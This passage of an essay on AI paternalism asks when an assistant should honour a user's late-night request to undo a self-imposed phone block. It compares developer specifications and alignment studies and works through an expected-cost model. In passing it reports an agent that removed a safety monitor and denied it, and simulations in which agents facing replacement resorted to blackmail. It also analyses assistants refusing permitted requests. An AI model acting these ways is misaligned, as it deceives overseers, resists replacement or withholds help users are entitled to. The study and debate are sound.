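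London and Heidari also want to distinguish real assistance from help with trivial goals unconnected to a person's well-being. Without that distinction, an assistant could count as very helpful while doing its user no good. But an outsider may easily misjudge what is trivial. For example, someone may need an hour of silly videos after a funeral. London and Heidari sensibly say they don't intend developers to automate their criteria.

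In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want assistants to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They recognise that this could become paternalism, and propose that users and communities should decide what their systems aim at. One person might choose an assistant that just follows instructions, and another might choose one that holds them to their long-term goals, which the paper calls "consented guidance". It contrasts this with "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets the goals.

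This proposal is the most promising for the phone user because the assistant's authority comes from the user. Its weakness is that people can withdraw consent. Someone who chose the strict assistant in January may ask for the lenient one at midnight in March, and then the original conflict recurs, this time over which assistant to use. And if people treat this setting as they treat pension plans, many will keep the developer's default.

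### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

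These values can conflict when a user wants something unwise. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that a model which takes instructions literally, or tries to win immediate approval, fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. But it says a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own, "risking paternalism or worse".

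OpenAI therefore tells the model to consider how a user might respond to more information or a chance to think. Its example is an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". This rule is consistent with Isaiah Berlin's objection to equating what a person would choose under other conditions with what they actually choose. Yudkowsky's imagined machine, by contrast, would act on humanity's corrected wishes without trying to persuade people first.

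In the midnight example, the assistant would presumably mention the noon request, ask whether anything has changed, and lift the block if the user still wanted it lifted. But OpenAI's warning concerns decisions that a model only predicts, and the phone user actually made one at noon. An assistant that kept the block could therefore claim to be respecting that decision. Faithfulness to human intent doesn't settle which of the user's two requests the assistant should follow.

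Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can decide how strict to be with their own customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI sets firm limits only where it thinks people need protection. One company could presumably sell a strict blocker and another a relaxed one.

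Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The angry email seems easy, since almost everybody agrees that waiting until morning is wise. Advising someone who wants to leave a secure job to paint is harder. A good assistant might mention the lost pension once, but mentioning it in every conversation for a month puts pressure on the person, even if each reminder is true and polite.

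Anthropic calls its equivalent document for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the latest changes have made the two documents more different. OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, along with other passages it regarded as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake because he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style.

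For the midnight request, a rule to raise a concern and then respect the user's answer is easy to check against a transcript, while a model with good character may cope better with a situation that no rule anticipated. But kind people often interfere in each other's lives, and someone may hide a friend's cigarettes out of affection. A model that learned to care about people but not to respect their choices would probably be more paternalistic than one that only followed instructions.

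### Do models follow the rules?

Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The week before, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested whether models follow their developers' published rules. They used a model to write prompts to test each rule, such as a request for encouragement from a student who has failed an exam. They gave the prompts to the developer's model, then had the same model judge whether its answers followed the rule. Anthropic's model passed 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

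The companies' scores are hard to compare because the rules differed for each model, and Google's dated from 2022. Ahmed and colleagues also chose questions likely to bring out both good and bad answers, so the models probably broke fewer rules in ordinary use. But a model might be lenient when marking its own work, although the results were similar when models from all three companies judged the answers. All these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

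A low score can also mean that the rule is badly written. OpenAI's rules required models to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer only generic advice and admit their lack of expertise. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them down for it. Training a model to score well on that rule might make the model worse at saving someone's life.

More recent work suggests that developers can teach written principles more effectively. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, used a document of principles partly adapted from Claude's constitution. They had a model generate dilemmas about the document, grade its own answers and train on the best ones. In simulations where an email agent faced replacement, the share of runs with blackmail or other unethical actions fell from 79 to 4 per cent. The model had trained only on single questions, so it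 had applied the principles in a new setting. Its accuracy when users disputed a correct statement rose only from 84 to 86 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for following the document, without the detailed marking schemes it had written for each dilemma. After this training, the model went further in carrying out harmful requests than it had before. So a good set of principles is not enough if the training doesn't make clear how to apply them.

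Neither experiment tests paternalism. Blackmail is clearly wrong, and researchers can count how often an agent does it. To test whether a model respects people's choices, they would need cases where some users are making a mistake and others are not. To pass, the model would have to help the second group without lecturing them. The researchers would also need to know which users were mistaken, which is as hard for them as for the assistant.

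### How an assistant differs from Mill's state

Mill aimed his rule at people who could compel others, and an assistant usually can't. If it declines to write an angry email, the user can still write it, and an assistant that argues against sending the email does only what Mill allowed any neighbour to do. But an assistant that controls a block on the user's phone comes closer to compelling the user, who can't do what they want on that phone until it acts. As companies let assistants manage people's money, appointments and devices, more of their refusals will stop users in this way.

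People can also leave an assistant more easily than a country, which gives developers a reason to treat users well and lets users escape a rule that doesn't suit them. This option helps less if the assistant holds years of someone's notes, if an employer has chosen it, or if every competitor has the same rule. Staying doesn't always show that someone is content, since many students kept using Instagram while wishing it didn't exist.

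A single company's rule can affect far more people than most laws. Laukkonen and colleagues report that over a billion people use AI systems such as chatbots each month. Suppose a million people a night ask an assistant to undo a restriction they had set themselves, and 30 per cent of them would regret it if the assistant agreed. Always refusing would be wrong for 700,000 of them, and always complying would be wrong for 300,000. A strict relative who makes the same mistake affects one person, and others in the family can see what happens in households with different rules. Mill wanted people to learn from each other's ways of living, which is harder when everyone gets the same advice.

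The one advantage of scale is that a company can test a rule on a small share of its users and change it within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the update that made its model flatter users. A parliament may take years to repeal a bad law. Testing helps only if the company measures the right thing, which OpenAI at first failed to do.

Mill's state could influence what people wanted through schools and custom, but it did so slowly. An assistant talks to the same person every day and can affect a wish just by asking about it. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor gives the odds as a chance of survival than as a risk of death. The same tired person may likewise answer "Shall I lift the block?" and "Do you want to give up on your plan?" differently.

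Finally, the company that owns the assistant has its own interests. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's desire for connection becomes a count of daily users for the company, then advertisements shown, then quarterly revenue. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed among its goals protecting itself "from legal and reputational harm". That goal is normal for a company and may make it more careful, but it isn't the user's goal. A company has a reason to lift every block if it earns money from late-night use, and to lift none if it fears newspaper stories about sleepless teenagers. Mill thought officials judged badly because they had too little at stake in other people's lives, whereas a company may have a great deal at stake, but not the same things as the user.

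### The midnight request in numbers

Developers have to choose a rule anyway, and a simple calculation can help. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the midnight request is a mistake, meaning that the user would be worse off with the block lifted. Wrongly lifting the block costs the user 10 units, mostly in lost sleep. Wrongly refusing costs 8, because the user misses something that matters. Asking "Has anything changed since noon?" costs 1 in annoyance and catches half the mistakes, and the assistant then does what the user says. The expected costs are:

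- complying: 10*p*
- asking: 1 + 5*p*
- refusing: 8(1 − *p*)

If the probability *p* that the user is wrong is 0.3, the expected harm is 3.0 from complying, 2.5 from asking and 5.6 from refusing, so the assistant should ask. If *p* is 0.1, the expected harm is 1.0 from complying and 1.5 from asking, so it should lift the block. Asking is better than complying once *p* exceeds 0.2, and refusing is better than asking only once *p* exceeds about 0.54. The assistant should therefore refuse only if it thinks the user is probably wrong, even though a wrong refusal does less harm than wrongly lifting the block.

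The answer changes with the circumstances. The lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Situation | *p* | Comply | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | 0.3 | 3.0 | **2.5** | 5.6 |
| The user can easily undo the result, so wrongly complying costs 2 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Nobody can undo the result, so wrongly complying costs 100 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 16.0 | **5.6** |
| At noon the user said to ignore any such request | 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | **3.2** |
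| The user is half asleep, and asking catches a tenth of mistakes | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | **4.0** |

The row on irreversible results applies more to a request to delete every photograph on a phone than to a request to scroll. Refusing does the least harm in the deletion case, but it is better to hide the photographs now and delete them after thirty days. The user can change their mind in that time, so the assistant can comply at once. Mill distrusted irrevocable commitments for much the same reason. Designers should look for ways to make decisions reversible before they decide how often to refuse.

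Prior consent matters partly as evidence. Someone who says at noon "ignore whatever I tell you at midnight" probably knows from experience that their midnight requests are mistakes, so *p* is higher. But they may not have foreseen every situation. If they explain at midnight that their sister is in labour, *p* might fall to 0.02, and the expected loss from complying would be only 0.2. A sensible assistant would therefore let the user give a reason even after an instruction to refuse.

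A less voluntary choice is more likely to be a mistake, but asking about it may also do less good. Someone who is half asleep may say yes to anything, and a fully awake user who has seen the same question every night for a month may tap the button without reading it. If asking catches only a tenth of mistakes, the expected loss from asking in the original case rises from 2.5 to 3.7, and the assistant would do better to comply. An assistant should ask only when the answer might make a difference.

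All these results depend on an estimate of *p*, which the assistant may get wrong. If it estimates *p* at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.1, and refuses, the expected loss is 7.2, compared with 1.5 for asking and 1.0 for complying. Asking protects against the assistant's overconfidence as well as the user's, and its expected loss is fairly small.

The calculation also has to use the user's losses. A company that counts only its own might assign a loss of 1 to a wrong refusal, for customer complaints, and 50 to a wrongly lifted block, for bad publicity. With *p* at 0.3, its expected loss would be 0.7 from refusing and 15 from complying, so it would refuse, although refusing is the worst of the three options for the user.

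### What the numbers leave out

The calculation assigns no penalty to refusing a request that really was a mistake. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide will object that the refusal still wrongs the user. One could add a penalty of 1 to every refusal. In the case where the user said at noon to ignore the request, the penalty would then be 4.2 for refusing and 4.0 for asking, so even a small allowance for the right changes the answer from refusing to asking.

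But this treats the user's right to decide as one consideration among several, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. Feinberg, in *Harm to Self*, would forbid refusing a choice that is voluntary enough, even if *p* is 0.99. A developer who agreed would delete the column for refusing and use the numbers only to decide between complying and asking. This is close to what OpenAI tells its models to do. The calculation is still useful, because people can have a right to decide and also be grateful for a reminder.

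Deleting the column doesn't settle whose decision the assistant should respect, because the same right supports both the noon request and the midnight one. The numbers can show which answer leaves the user better off, but not whether the noon user had the authority to bind the midnight user.

The assistant could avoid much of this trouble by asking at noon what kind of block the user wants. It might offer a block that lifts on request, one that lifts after a ten-minute wait, or one that holds until morning except for messages from family. The user would then answer once instead of every night. Because this lets the user's preference at noon decide what happens at night, the assistant should ask again after a week or two, when the user can say whether the nights the block held were better than the nights it didn't.
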